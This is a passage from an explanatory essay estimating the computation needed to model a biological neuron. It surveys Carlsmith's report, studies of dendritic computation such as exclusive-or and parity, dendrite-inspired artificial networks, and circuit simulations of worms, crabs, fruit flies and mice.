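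On these two scores, the small models of the layer 5 neuron are therefore at least as accurate as the large network. It is harder to say how far either falls short of the neuron itself in ways that would matter to a brain. Baccus told Carlsmith that correlation scores don't account for what a signal means, and gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes.

### Predictions of living cells

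All the results so far come from models that imitate other models. Simple models often do worse on living pyramidal cells. Carlsmith lists a 2014 study in which Richard Naud and colleagues used a two-compartment model to predict the spikes of layer 5 pyramidal neurons kept alive in a dish. They injected fluctuating currents into the soma and the upper dendrite, and the predicted spikes coincided with the real ones at a rate of 50 per cent.

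A living cell doesn't respond identically when it receives the same current twice, so even a perfect model could not reach 100 per cent. After the researchers allowed for this, the score rose to 72 per cent, which means the model still failed to reproduce more than a quarter of the cell's repeatable behaviour. The best comparable models had reached 76 per cent when the current went only into the soma.

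Other results in Carlsmith's list show that the accuracy of simple models depends on the cell. In a review by Naud and Gerstner, simple models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, and 60 to 100 per cent for a class of fast-firing inhibitory neurons. One of these models predicted 96 per cent of the spikes of a detailed computer model to within two milliseconds. The tests used different inputs, but the contrast suggests that a model that accurately copies a simulation may not copy a real cell as well.

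Most of these tests also inject current only into the soma, which bypasses the dendrites, where much of the disputed complexity lies. Naud and colleagues injected current at two points, but that still doesn't reproduce thousands of synapses active in different places at different times, so none of these tests covers the neuron's full input-output mapping.

Simple models do better in the retina, where researchers can control the natural input by showing the cells a film. In results the neuroscientist Markus Meister presented in 2016, the output of a linear filter followed by one nonlinear function had a correlation of 80 per cent with the response of the retina's output cells. The cells' own responses to two showings of the same film had a correlation of about 85 to 90 per cent. But the retina may be easier to model than the cortex, and people are less likely to publish a model that fails,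 so a list of successes overstates how well simple models work.

The poor predictions don't show how much computation a better model would need. The mapping in living neurons might take far more computation than a two-compartment model can provide, or researchers might have chosen the wrong equations or settings. Carlsmith notes that better accuracy need not take more FLOPs. For example, the ELM neuron modeled the simulated cell more accurately than a network that took over a thousand times as much computation.

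### What a large ratio would mean

Carlsmith points out that needing one thing to predict another doesn't mean the second can do whatever the first can. People may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's other jobs. Likewise, even if every accurate copy of a neuron needed about 1,000 artificial units, the neuron might not be able to do everything those units can.

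The number of artificial units needed to copy one neuron is also hard to interpret without knowing how many neurons it takes to copy one artificial unit. Approximating a straight ramp closely takes many sine waves, and approximating many cycles of a sine wave takes a polynomial with many terms. These results show that each kind of curve is inefficient at approximating the other, not that either is more complex. Beniaguev and colleagues examined only how many artificial units it takes to copy a neuron.

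Imitating one artificial unit could also take many neurons. An artificial unit can output a finely graded number at every step, while a neuron either fires or doesn't in a given millisecond. Representing 256 levels within a millisecond by the number of neurons that fire would take at least 255 neurons. This would not make an artificial unit 255 times as powerful as a neuron, and part of the 1,000-to-1 ratio may come from the same kind of mismatch.

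The ratio for one neuron may also not hold for many. Suppose a copy of one neuron uses 900 units to detect input patterns that a group of neurons share, and 100 for what is particular to that neuron. Copying one neuron takes 1,000 units, but copying 100 neurons from the group takes 10,900, or 109 each. The copies could perhaps also be less accurate, and so need fewer units, if the brain uses the neurons' combined output and the copies' errors partly cancel out. But neurons with different inputs share less, and errors don't cancel if every copy misses the same kind of event, such as a spikelet.

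Some evidence counts against the most extreme version of this argument, in which enough simple units can replace complex ones without using more resources. In a 2026 study, Spieler and colleagues built networks of ELM neurons and divided a fixed number of parameters among the neurons in different ways. They trained the networks to add spoken digits and to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. Networks with units of intermediate complexity did best on both tasks. On the text task, the best network had 512 units with 15 memory variables each. With four times as many parameters, the best had 1,024 units with 25 each.

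The smallest accurate copy of the layer 5 neuron also had fifteen memory variables. The match may be a coincidence, since the best number changed with the parameter budget, and these networks learned by a method that brains probably don't use. The researchers tested only one family of units and did not examine how many simple units it takes to copy a group of pyramidal neurons. But with the same number of parameters, their networks did worse when the units were very simple, so at least in this design, some complexity inside each unit was a good use of parameters.

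## What useful computation a single neuron can perform

Suppose one neuron can do a useful task, and the smallest network of simple artificial units that does it equally well has $k$ units. A program could then use $k$ units in place of the neuron for that task, even if reproducing all of the neuron's spikes would take a far larger network. Finding $k$ tests functional cost more directly than measuring how hard the neuron is to imitate, because a neuron could also be hard to imitate due to behaviour that helps with no task. Hebrew University's press release on human neurons conflates the two measures by treating neurons that are harder to imitate as more computationally powerful.

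If each unit has $n$ inputs and updates $r$ times per second, $k$ units need at most about $2knr$ FLOP/s. With 1,000 inputs and 100 updates per second, that is 200,000 FLOP/s per unit. A neuron equivalent to three units would then need 600,000 FLOP/s, and one equivalent to 1,000 units would need 200 million. Even the larger figure is a hundredth of what the seven-layer imitating network needs.

A value of $k$ applies only to the task that produced it, and a harder task might give a larger $k$. A neuron may also do badly because the researchers failed to find good synaptic strengths for it. Showing that a neuron could do a task with the right synapses doesn't show that any neuron in a brain does it.

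### Teaching a simulated neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test of this kind: teaching their layer 5 neuron to classify handwritten digits. Segev went further and told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers should replace each simple unit in their networks with a small deep network that represents a neuron. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called it an open question "whether there's an actual computational advantage" in doing so, and said the work laid the foundation for finding out.

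An early attempt on the same model neuron gave a value of $k$ close to one. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev taught the neuron to fire in response to some patterns of active synapses and stay silent for others. They also taught it to tell two patterns apart after random errors had switched some synapses on or off. The neuron did about as well as a single artificial unit. However, they trained it with the perceptron rule, which was designed for a unit that only adds up its inputs, so the neuron had little chance to learn a use for its dendrites.

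*What can a neuron compute*, the June 2026 preprint, uses a training method called TwinProp that can take the dendrites into account. Training a neuron efficiently requires knowing how a small change at each synapse would affect the output, which is hard to calculate for a detailed compartmental model but easy for an artificial network. TwinProp therefore calculates these effects in an artificial network that imitates the detailed model, then uses them to adjust the strengths of the model's synapses and their positions on the dendrites.

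After this training, a simulated layer 5 neuron from a rat classified natural images and sounds much more accurately than either a perceptron or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It did markedly worse when the researchers removed its NMDA receptors and other voltage-dependent mechanisms, or when they collapsed the structure of its dendrites. So the dendrites contributed to the classification, at least in the simulation. Both comparison models are single point neurons, so beating them shows that $k$ is more than one for these tasks, but not whether it is three or 300.

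### Dendritic trees as classifiers

*Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (Jones and Kording, 2020) compares a model of a dendritic tree with small networks. The tree is much more abstract than a compartmental model. Each unit takes two inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to their weighted sum and passes the result toward the soma, where a single unit gives a yes-or-no output.

Because a neuron either fires or doesn't, they used tasks with two possible answers. They took seven standard image sets, each with at least ten classes, and kept the two classes in each that a linear classifier separated least well. The task from MNIST, a set of digit images, was therefore to choose between two digits, not ten. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the sets. Guessing would give 50%.

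| Images | Linear classifier | One tree | Network with 2 hidden units | 32 trees | Network with 64 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87.5 | 92.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 67.5 | 79.0 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 58.2 | 85.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 67.9 | 80.4 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 90.9 |
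| House numbers (SVHN) | 51.9 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 56.5 |

The network with two hidden units has three units in total, counting its output unit, and about as many weights as one tree. On the first four sets, one tree did better than the linear classifier but clearly worse than this network, so $k$ is between one and three. No model did much better than guessing on the photographs, so we can learn little about any of them from that task.

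The linear classifier may also be a weak stand-in for a single unit. It computes its weights from the averages and spread of the two classes instead of adjusting them to reduce errors. A well-trained single unit might have come closer to the tree's performance.

The 32 trees represent a neuron that receives every input 32 times, on different branches. On three of the sets they roughly matched the network with 64 hidden units, which would suggest a $k$ near 65. But on handwritten digits they beat the three-unit network by less than one percentage point, so three units achieve nearly the same performance there. The arrangement also needs 32 times as many weights as one tree, and 32 contacts from each input, whereas an axon makes only about four contacts with each neuron it connects to, according to a count that Jones and Kording cite.

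Running one tree takes little compute. For an image of 1,024 pixels, the tree has 2,047 weights and uses each one once, so one run takes about 4,100 FLOPs plus the nonlinear functions. A single artificial unit with the same inputs takes about 2,050 FLOPs.

Repeated contacts may be more useful when timing matters. A contact far out on a dendrite produces a slower response at the soma than one close to it, so an axon that makes several contacts at different distances produces a mixture of fast and slow responses. Learning can adjust this mixture so that the neuron responds to input that arrives in a particular order (Beniaguev, Shapira and colleagues, 2023, *Multiple Synaptic Contacts combined with Dendritic Filtering enhance Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognition*).

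The "filter-and-fire" neuron is an integrate-and-fire neuron with dendrites that only change the timing of each input. When trained in simulation to fire at exact times in response to particular patterns, it could learn about three times as many patterns as an ordinary integrate-and-fire neuron. It also learned to recognise handwritten digits, a task on which the ordinary model failed. Measured by memory, the neuron is therefore worth about three simple ones, even without NMDA spikes.

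### Exclusive-or

The best-known claim that one neuron can do the work of a network concerns exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. Take a unit that fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four conditions:

$$0 < \theta, \qquad w_1 \ge \theta, \qquad w_2 \ge \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 < \theta$$

A single threshold unit, which fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold $\theta$, cannot compute the XOR of two binary inputs. It must stay silent when neither input is active, so $\theta$ must be positive. It must fire for either input alone, so each weight must be at least $\theta$. The weights then sum to at least $2\theta$, which is more than $\theta$, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active, when it should stay silent.

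Three units can do it. If square brackets stand for 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false, the units compute

$$h_1 = [x_1 + x_2 \ge 1], \qquad h_2 = [x_1 + x_2 \ge 2], \qquad y = [h_1 - h_2 \ge 1]$$

Here $h_1$ detects at least one active input, $h_2$ detects two, and the output $y$ fires when $h_1$ is active and $h_2$ is not. Two units are enough if the output unit also receives the original inputs, since it can compute $[x_1 + x_2 - 2h_2 \ge 1]$.

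A single unit can compute exclusive-or, responding to either of two inputs but not to both, if its response rises with its input and then falls again. Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a calcium-dependent dendritic spike with this property in slices of human cortex. The spike is largest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and stronger input makes it smaller. If two groups of synapses can each trigger the spike alone, activating both together may suppress it.

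The recordings establish that the spike exists, but the exclusive-or result came from a computer model that the team built from those recordings (Medical Xpress, 2020). In the model, according to the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the upper dendrite computes something like exclusive-or, while the soma computes something closer to an ordinary OR and fires when either input is active. The neuron's output may therefore differ from the dendrite's.

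Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020) reported that theorists had considered exclusive-or unsolvable for a single neuron. That is true of point neurons whose response only grows with their input, but the human dendritic spike is a real exception. This exception supports a $k$ of two or three units per neuron, not 1,000.

The neuron in *What can a neuron compute* also learned exclusive-or and the harder task of 10-bit parity, which is to tell whether an odd number of ten inputs is active. Changing any single input changes the answer, so adding up evidence from the separate inputs doesn't work. The preprint describes such abilities as usually attributed to multilayer networks, but a network of only 11 units can compute 10-bit parity. By the method used for exclusive-or, ten hidden units detect at least one active input, at least two, and so on up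 to ten, and an output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs to get the answer.

Four units are enough to compute the parity of ten inputs if they can also receive the original inputs. They compute the binary digits of the number of active inputs, from the eights to the ones, and the last digit shows whether the number is odd. The task is even easier with a unit that multiplies its inputs. If each input is +1 or −1, multiplying all ten takes nine multiplications, and the sign of the product gives the parity. *Single Neuron for Solving XOR like Nonlinear Problems* uses one artificial unit of this kind for both exclusive-or and parity.

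The simulated neuron also learned random rules. These need not give a larger $k$, even though they have no pattern to exploit, because a program can store the answers in a table. For a random rule on ten inputs, the table has 1,024 one-bit entries, and using it takes no arithmetic.

### ANDs, ORs and separate branches

The theory that Byrnes cites, in which dendritic spikes amount to simple ANDs and ORs, describes a neuron that does more than one simple unit can. Suppose a neuron should fire for a red square or a blue circle, but not for a red circle or a blue square:

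$$(\text{red} \wedge \text{square}) \vee (\text{blue} \wedge \text{circle})$$

A single unit with one weight for each feature can't fire for a red square and for a blue circle while staying silent for a red circle and for a blue square. To fire for the first two, the weights for red and square must add up to at least the threshold $\theta$, and so must those for blue and circle, so all four weights add up to at least $2\theta$. To stay silent for the other two, the weights for red and circle must add up to less than $\theta$, and so must those for blue and square, so the same four weights must also add up to less than $2\theta$.

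A neuron with two active branches can solve the problem. The synapses for red and square sit on one branch, and those for blue and circle sit on the other. Each branch produces a spike only when both of its inputs are active, and a spike from either branch makes the soma fire. In *Branch-specific plasticity enables self-organization of nonlinear computation in single neurons*, Legenstein and Maass found in simulations that learning rules acting separately on each branch were enough for a single neuron to learn to bind features like this by itself.

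In simple units, this neuron has a $k$ of three, one for each branch and one for the soma. A program can compute the same function with two ANDs and an OR, which is less work than the multiplications and additions of one ordinary unit with four inputs, so a large $k$ does not always mean a lot of computation.

The same is true of a whole neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a simulation in which a human layer 2/3 neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. If each of these counts as one unit, and the soma as another, the human neuron has a $k$ of 26. If it has 10,000 synapses, adding up the inputs takes about 20,000 FLOPs per update, the same as in a single unit, because each synapse belongs to only one branch. The nonlinear functions add roughly 300 FLOPs, so computing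 all 26 units takes about as many FLOPs as computing one unit with the same number of synapses.

That calculation treats an NMDA spike as a function of the input at one moment. A program would also need to keep a running value for each branch, which adds little computation. It is harder to tell whether the AND-OR theory leaves out something the brain needs.

### Dendrites in artificial networks

If dendrites organize computation well, copying their arrangement might improve artificial networks. Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, built networks with a layer of dendrites followed by a layer of somas. Each dendrite is an ordinary artificial unit, but it sends its output to only one soma, and in most versions it receives only 16 pixels of the image. They compared these networks on five sets of images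 with ordinary networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below.

The gains in accuracy were mostly small. On the ten-digit MNIST task, the best dendritic network got 98.6 per cent right and the best ordinary network 98.0. On images of clothing, the scores were 90.3 and 89.3. The difference was larger on colour photographs, where dendritic networks with 16 pixels per dendrite reached 57.0 per cent and ordinary networks 49.1. Convolutional networks, which also restrict each unit to a small patch of the image, get well over 90 per cent on the same photographs. The dendritic networks are therefore not a competitive way to recognise images, but their scores are evidence about a design principle.

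The reduction in adjustable weights was much larger. Dendritic networks with restricted input needed between ten and 1,000 times fewer weights to match the best ordinary network. They were also less prone to overfitting, or learning details of the training images that don't help with new ones. When the researchers showed the classes of clothing one after another instead of mixed together, the best dendritic network scored 59.7 per cent and the ordinary one scored 28.5 per cent.

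Fewer weights should mean fewer FLOPs, but in practice they didn't. Take a network with 784 pixels, 512 dendrites, 256 somas and ten outputs. Leaving out the constant term in each unit, the number of weights is

$$784 \times 512 + 512 \times 256 + 256 \times 10 = 535{,}040$$

if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and

$$16 \times 512 + 512 + 256 \times 10 = 11{,}264$$

if the connections follow the dendritic design. Since a network like this uses each weight once per image, the second version could run with about 47 times fewer FLOPs. But Chavlis and Poirazi built it on standard software, which stores the full set of weights and multiplies the unwanted ones by zero. The network did all the arithmetic of the larger version, and had to apply the zeros again after every training step, so it needed more FLOPs in total. They say that avoiding this would take custom-made code.

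It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from dendrites in particular. Ordinary networks improved when they were given the same restricted view of the image. Networks that also had the same number of connections, placed at random, came even closer to the dendritic network's performance. The tree-like arrangement still did better than both, but by a smaller margin. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having few, well-chosen connections, which engineers can use without modelling a neuron.

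These results fit better with dendrites making a computation more efficient than with dendrites making an otherwise impossible computation possible. A researcher interviewed in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Smarter wiring* (2026) expected dendrites to point the way to more efficient solutions. The researcher also wanted to know whether there is any complex function a brain could not perform without them, and said nobody had seen evidence of one.

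### Learning

The tests so far measure what a neuron can do once its synapses have the right strengths, but dendrites may also help to set those strengths. When a brain makes a mistake, some of the synapses involved should become stronger and others weaker. The problem of working out which ones is called credit assignment. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed.

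A copy that reproduced a neuron's firing with fixed synapses would lack this function. It would also leave out activity in the dendrites that doesn't immediately affect the soma. Recent work suggests that this activity matters. Voltage recordings from neurons in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed that dendrites could act independently of the soma. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports that dendrites at different distances from the soma play different roles in learning and memory. According to *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (UT Southwestern, 2026), their separate computations help neurons store memories and anticipate the future.

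Several groups have proposed ways for dendrites to do something like backpropagation. *Discrimination and learning of temporal input sequences*, a study of a simulated Purkinje cell, credits Lillicrap and colleagues with one such proposal and Payeur and colleagues with a successful implementation. One version of the idea relies on bursts, the rapid groups of spikes that a calcium spike in the upper dendrites can cause. Ordinary input reaches the lower dendrites and determines how often the neuron fires. Feedback about errors reaches the upper dendrites and determines how many of those firings are bursts. A simplified learning rule of this kind is

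$$\Delta w = \eta\,(b - p\,e)\,x$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in a synapse's strength and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The variable $e$ is 1 when the neuron fires either a single spike or a burst, and $b$ is 1 only for a burst. Finally, $p$ is the usual fraction of bursts, and $x$ is a fading trace of the synapse's recent input.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01, $p$ is 0.2 and $x$ is 0.5. A burst strengthens the synapse by $0.01 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.004$, and a single spike weakens it by 0.001. If one firing in five is a burst, as usual, the changes cancel on average. If feedback raises the fraction to three in ten, the synapse gains an average of 0.0005 each time the neuron fires. Synapses with no recent input have an $x$ near zero and hardly change.

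Learning takes a modest amount of computation per synapse. The program calculates $\eta(b - pe)$ once for the whole neuron, so changing each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. Updating the trace takes about 11 FLOPs, counting ten for the exponential function, and the program has to do this whenever a spike arrives at the synapse and whenever the neuron fires. The total is about 12 FLOPs for each arriving spike and 13 for each firing. If both happen once per second, learning takes about 25 FLOP/s per synapse, or 250,000 FLOP/s for a neuron with 10,000 synapses.

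Learning would add about 5 per cent to the 5 million FLOP/s of the smallest accurate copy of the layer 5 neuron, and almost nothing to the $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s of the original imitating network. But Byrnes allows one FLOP for each arriving spike, and at these rates learning would take 25 times that. Real synapses may also change over several timescales, and each timescale would need its own trace. Ten traces per synapse would raise the computation for learning to about 2.5 million FLOP/s per neuron.

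The brain may not use its dendrites for this purpose. On the website Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, O'Reilly argues that neurons carry the error in how their activity changes over time. The network settles into one state and then another, and the difference between the two determines whether each synapse strengthens or weakens. If he is right, an accurate copy of the neurons' firing would include the error signal.

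## Whether circuits and behaviour depend on the neuron's full detail

The weakest point in Byrnes's comparison of neurons with transistors and calculators is that engineers design digital chips so that most of a transistor's physics doesn't matter, but nobody designed neurons that way. If small physical differences inside a neuron spread through a circuit and change what an animal does, a program that leaves them out may not do the circuit's job.

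### Which signals stay clean

No two transistors are exactly alike. If a signal passes through 50 amplifiers in a row and each makes it 2 per cent too weak, it ends up at $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$ of its correct size. Digital gates prevent this through signal restoration. If a chip represents 1 as one volt and 0 as zero volts, a gate that receives 0.9 volts responds almost exactly as it would to a full volt, so the next gate gets a clean signal and the errors don't build up. Most chips also have a clock, which gives voltages time to settle before the next step uses them.

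Spikes do something similar. They are all-or-nothing and the axon regenerates them as they travel, so a neuron that barely reaches its threshold sends roughly the same spike as one that goes well past it.

But the threshold doesn't restore a spike's timing, and a neuron with a slightly leakier membrane may fire a few milliseconds late. The threshold can also magnify small differences. If it lies at −55 millivolts, a neuron that peaks at −55.1 sends nothing and one that peaks at −54.9 sends a full spike. Chip designers keep signals away from such borderline values, but nothing obvious does this for neurons. Stephen Larson, who co-founded a project to simulate a worm, says in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* (2020) that in a system as nonlinear as the brain, a small difference can have large effects that spread from one neuron to many.

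Most voltages in the dendrites are graded, so they can take any value in a range, and their exact size affects the result. An NMDA spike partly removes this variation, because it brings a stretch of branch to about the same voltage whenever enough nearby inputs arrive together. The dendritic spike that Gidon and colleagues found in human neurons does not, because it shrinks as the input grows. Some neurons don't spike at all. Carlsmith notes that the light-sensitive cells of the eye release neurotransmitter in graded amounts, and Larson says that almost none of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans* spike.

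Even so, a circuit can carry unrestored signals without depending on their exact values. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019) that only about 20 per cent of spikes in the central nervous system trigger neurotransmitter release. If the failures are random, a circuit has to work even though about four out of five spikes at a given synapse have no effect. Such a circuit seems unlikely to depend on tiny differences in dendritic voltage. But De Schutter adds that nobody has fully explained the failures and that the brain might control them in complicated ways. Several experts suggested to Carlsmith that noise limits how much computation the brain's work can require, but he did not find a way to calculate the limit.

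### Two readings of evolution

De Schutter argues that evolution must work by adding complexity, not by simplifying. If only one type of ion channel could end a spike, a single mutation that disabled it would kill the animal. With a second type that can do the same job, the animal would survive and its descendants could go on changing. He therefore expects functions to overlap at every level, from proteins to brain regions, and criticises papers that find one function for a part without checking whether it has others.

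The need for backup channels doesn't itself make the brain's job harder to compute, because a program that never has to survive a mutation can leave them out. A backup matters more if it also does something else, such as keeping the neuron stable when the temperature changes. A modeller who tested the neuron at only one temperature would remove the channel and notice nothing wrong. De Schutter calls it "a dangerous game" to simplify the brain's mechanisms before understanding them.

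He also says that people often confuse this question with how to build AI, and that an AI system could probably have very little to do with how the brain works. His argument, like Chirimuuta's, is therefore about the brain's algorithms and not about every way of doing the same job.

Two other experts who spoke to Carlsmith, a physicist and a neuroscientist, drew the opposite lesson from evolution. Early neurons probably did something very simple, such as triggering a movement in response to a stimulus. Evolution tends to adjust and recombine parts that already work, and neurons in the human brain don't look very different from those of simple organisms. On this view, human intelligence comes from connecting many simple parts in new ways. Carlsmith finds the idea interesting but did not look into it.

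The argument from similarity works only if the neurons of simple organisms are simple, and Byrnes gives a reason to doubt this. He accepts that the gap between a neuron's full behaviour and its useful function is smaller in microscopic worms and probably in some circuits of the human brainstem. A worm has so few neurons that it may have to use every quirk of their responses. By contrast, he expects the algorithms behind language and science to consist of specific, well-defined operations, which are unlikely to match everything a neuron does. If he is right about worms, a human neuron could resemble a worm's and still be complicated, but the cortex might depend less on that complexity.

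### A worm with 302 neurons

Larson's project, OpenWorm, tries to simulate *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he said that no model had yet reproduced even half of what the worm's nervous system does. A very simple network can make a simulated worm crawl forwards, but it needs new training to switch to crawling backwards. Even then, nobody knows whether the simulated worm reverses as often as the real one, or for the same reasons.

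Larson doubts that integrate-and-fire neurons will be enough, so OpenWorm uses models roughly as detailed as Hodgkin-Huxley, with some additions. At 1.2 million FLOP/s each, 302 basic Hodgkin-Huxley neurons take about 360 million FLOP/s. That is less than a fiftieth of what the seven-layer network takes to copy one cortical neuron. Simulating the worm may therefore require fairly detailed neurons but little computation. Lack of computing power doesn't explain why the simulation is incomplete. Larson attributes this partly to measurement, since researchers were only starting to be able to record the activity of the worm's nervous system well enough.

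### The crab's stomach rhythm

Neuroscientists know much more about a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, which produces rhythms that control muscles. In one of these, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a repeating order. Carlsmith cites a 2004 study in which Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, each with three model cells. They varied synapse strengths and cell properties, and very different settings produced similar rhythms.

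*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* models a circuit of three single-compartment cells, which have no dendrites but do have several kinds of ion channel. Seven inhibitory synapses connect them. The circuit's rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels, so a model of this circuit can represent the synapses less precisely than the channels.

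Even simpler units can produce the rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* uses networks in which each unit has a single variable $y$. The standard equation for such a unit is

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j)$$

Here $\tau_i$ sets how quickly the unit responds, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, $\theta_j$ shifts unit $j$'s threshold, and $\sigma$ is a smooth S-shaped function. A circuit of three units has 15 settings: nine connection strengths, three response speeds and three thresholds. Among circuits with closely matching rhythms, seven of the 15 settings varied over more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. Under looser criteria, the circuits produced eight distinguishable types of rhythm, so how much the settings can vary depends on how closely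 the rhythms have to match.

If the circuit only had to keep this rhythm going, a program could do the same with a timer and an ordered list of muscles to activate. Carlsmith suspects that something like this would work, though he isn't sure which features of the rhythm matter.

Eve Marder, who has worked on the circuit for decades, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020) that single-compartment models reproduce the rhythms, but that most models fail to reproduce the animal's smooth transitions between ways of operating. She compares these transitions to an animal speeding up from a walk to a run without falling over. If a modeller reduces a neuron with eight types of channel to one with three, a small change in conditions can make the simplified neuron's behaviour jump. One hypothesis is that neurons have many channels with overlapping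 functions because the overlap makes these transitions smooth.

Evidence from crabs gives her view some support. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important settings of the circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals. The animals cope well with large changes in temperature and acidity, but under extreme conditions the rhythm breaks down, revealing differences between them that were hidden before. Comparing only their normal rhythms would have led to the conclusion that these differences didn't matter.

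This is a good reason to keep the extra channels, but not to add a dendritic tree. If computation grows in proportion to the number of channel types, a single compartment with eight types takes about $8/3 \times 1.2 = 3.2$ million FLOP/s, still around 6,000 times less than the seven-layer network. Marder also stresses that slow chemical changes interact with fast electrical ones, so a full model would need slow variables too. These could take little extra computation because they change slowly, but researchers would first have to find out which ones matter.

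Dendritic detail can matter even when a neuron's function is simple, as in a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Carlsmith reports that researchers think the physics of its dendrites and cell body carries out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. The locust needs the dendrites because it has no other way to do this arithmetic, but a program could do the three operations directly, without simulating any compartments.

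### A fly brain made of simple neurons

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a fly's behaviour they could predict from its wiring. They simulated 127,400 neurons of the fruit fly's brain, using a map of about 50 million synaptic connections from electron microscope images. All are integrate-and-fire neurons with the same constants. Each neuron's voltage follows its input with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. When another neuron fires, the input jumps up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. The model leaves out the neurons' shapes. The researchers took the constants from earlier work, except for the strength per synapse, which they could adjust.

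At roughly ten FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, updating the whole brain takes about 1.3 billion FLOP/s, plus a little for each spike. That is about a sixteenth of the compute the seven-layer network uses to copy one cortical neuron.

The main tests concerned feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether this segment moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and ten of them moved the segment. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four moved it.

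The model predicted 101 of the 106 results correctly, but 92 of the types had no effect, so always predicting "no movement" would have been right 92 times. More impressively, the model identified ten of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments, or 84 per cent if the 106-type experiment is excluded.

Some of the correct predictions were not obvious from the map. One group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connects directly to a neuron involved in grooming, yet the model predicted that the group would barely activate it, because three inhibitory neurons cancel the direct signal. Recordings in flies confirmed the weak activation. The strengths of the connections also mattered a great deal. When the researchers shuffled them at random, sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations,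 compared with every simulation that used the correct strengths.

The model's failures also help to show which details it needs. It made wrong predictions about two types of neuron, Phantom and Tentacular, both probably inhibitory. The model's neurons never fire without input, so an inhibitory neuron activated by itself has nothing to suppress. In a real fly, Phantom may silence another inhibitory neuron, releasing the feeding circuit. A third type, Usnea, affected feeding in living flies but not in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can spread well beyond a single synapse. When they reduced the activity of a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, it had the same effect as silencing Usnea.

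Neither explanation involves the shape of a neuron, so a modeller could address both by giving neurons some background activity and adding slow chemical signals, without using more compartments. The authors think that representing the neurons' shapes better might improve later models, but they did not test this.

The tests were also fairly undemanding. Most checked whether activating or silencing one set of neurons would affect another neuron or a simple movement, such as extending the proboscis or grooming an antenna. The researchers don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and they warn that it may get precise timing wrong. The results are good evidence that these circuits don't need much detail inside each neuron, but weaker evidence about tasks that depend on precise timing or learning.

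### Dendrites and detection in mice

Experiments on mice give more direct evidence that dendrites affect behaviour. In 2016, Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to lick when they felt a whisker move, and recorded calcium signals in the upper dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons. Some movements were easy to feel and others were near or below the limit of what the mice could detect. According to the review *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, the calcium signals predicted whether a mouse would notice a movement near that limit.

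The researchers then used a drug or light to change the dendrites' activity. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* reports that suppressing the dendrites made the mice detect fewer whisker movements, and activating them made the mice detect more. Activating the dendrites also caused false alarms, in which a mouse licked although no whisker had moved. So the dendrites' activity helped to cause the behaviour rather than just occurring at the same time.

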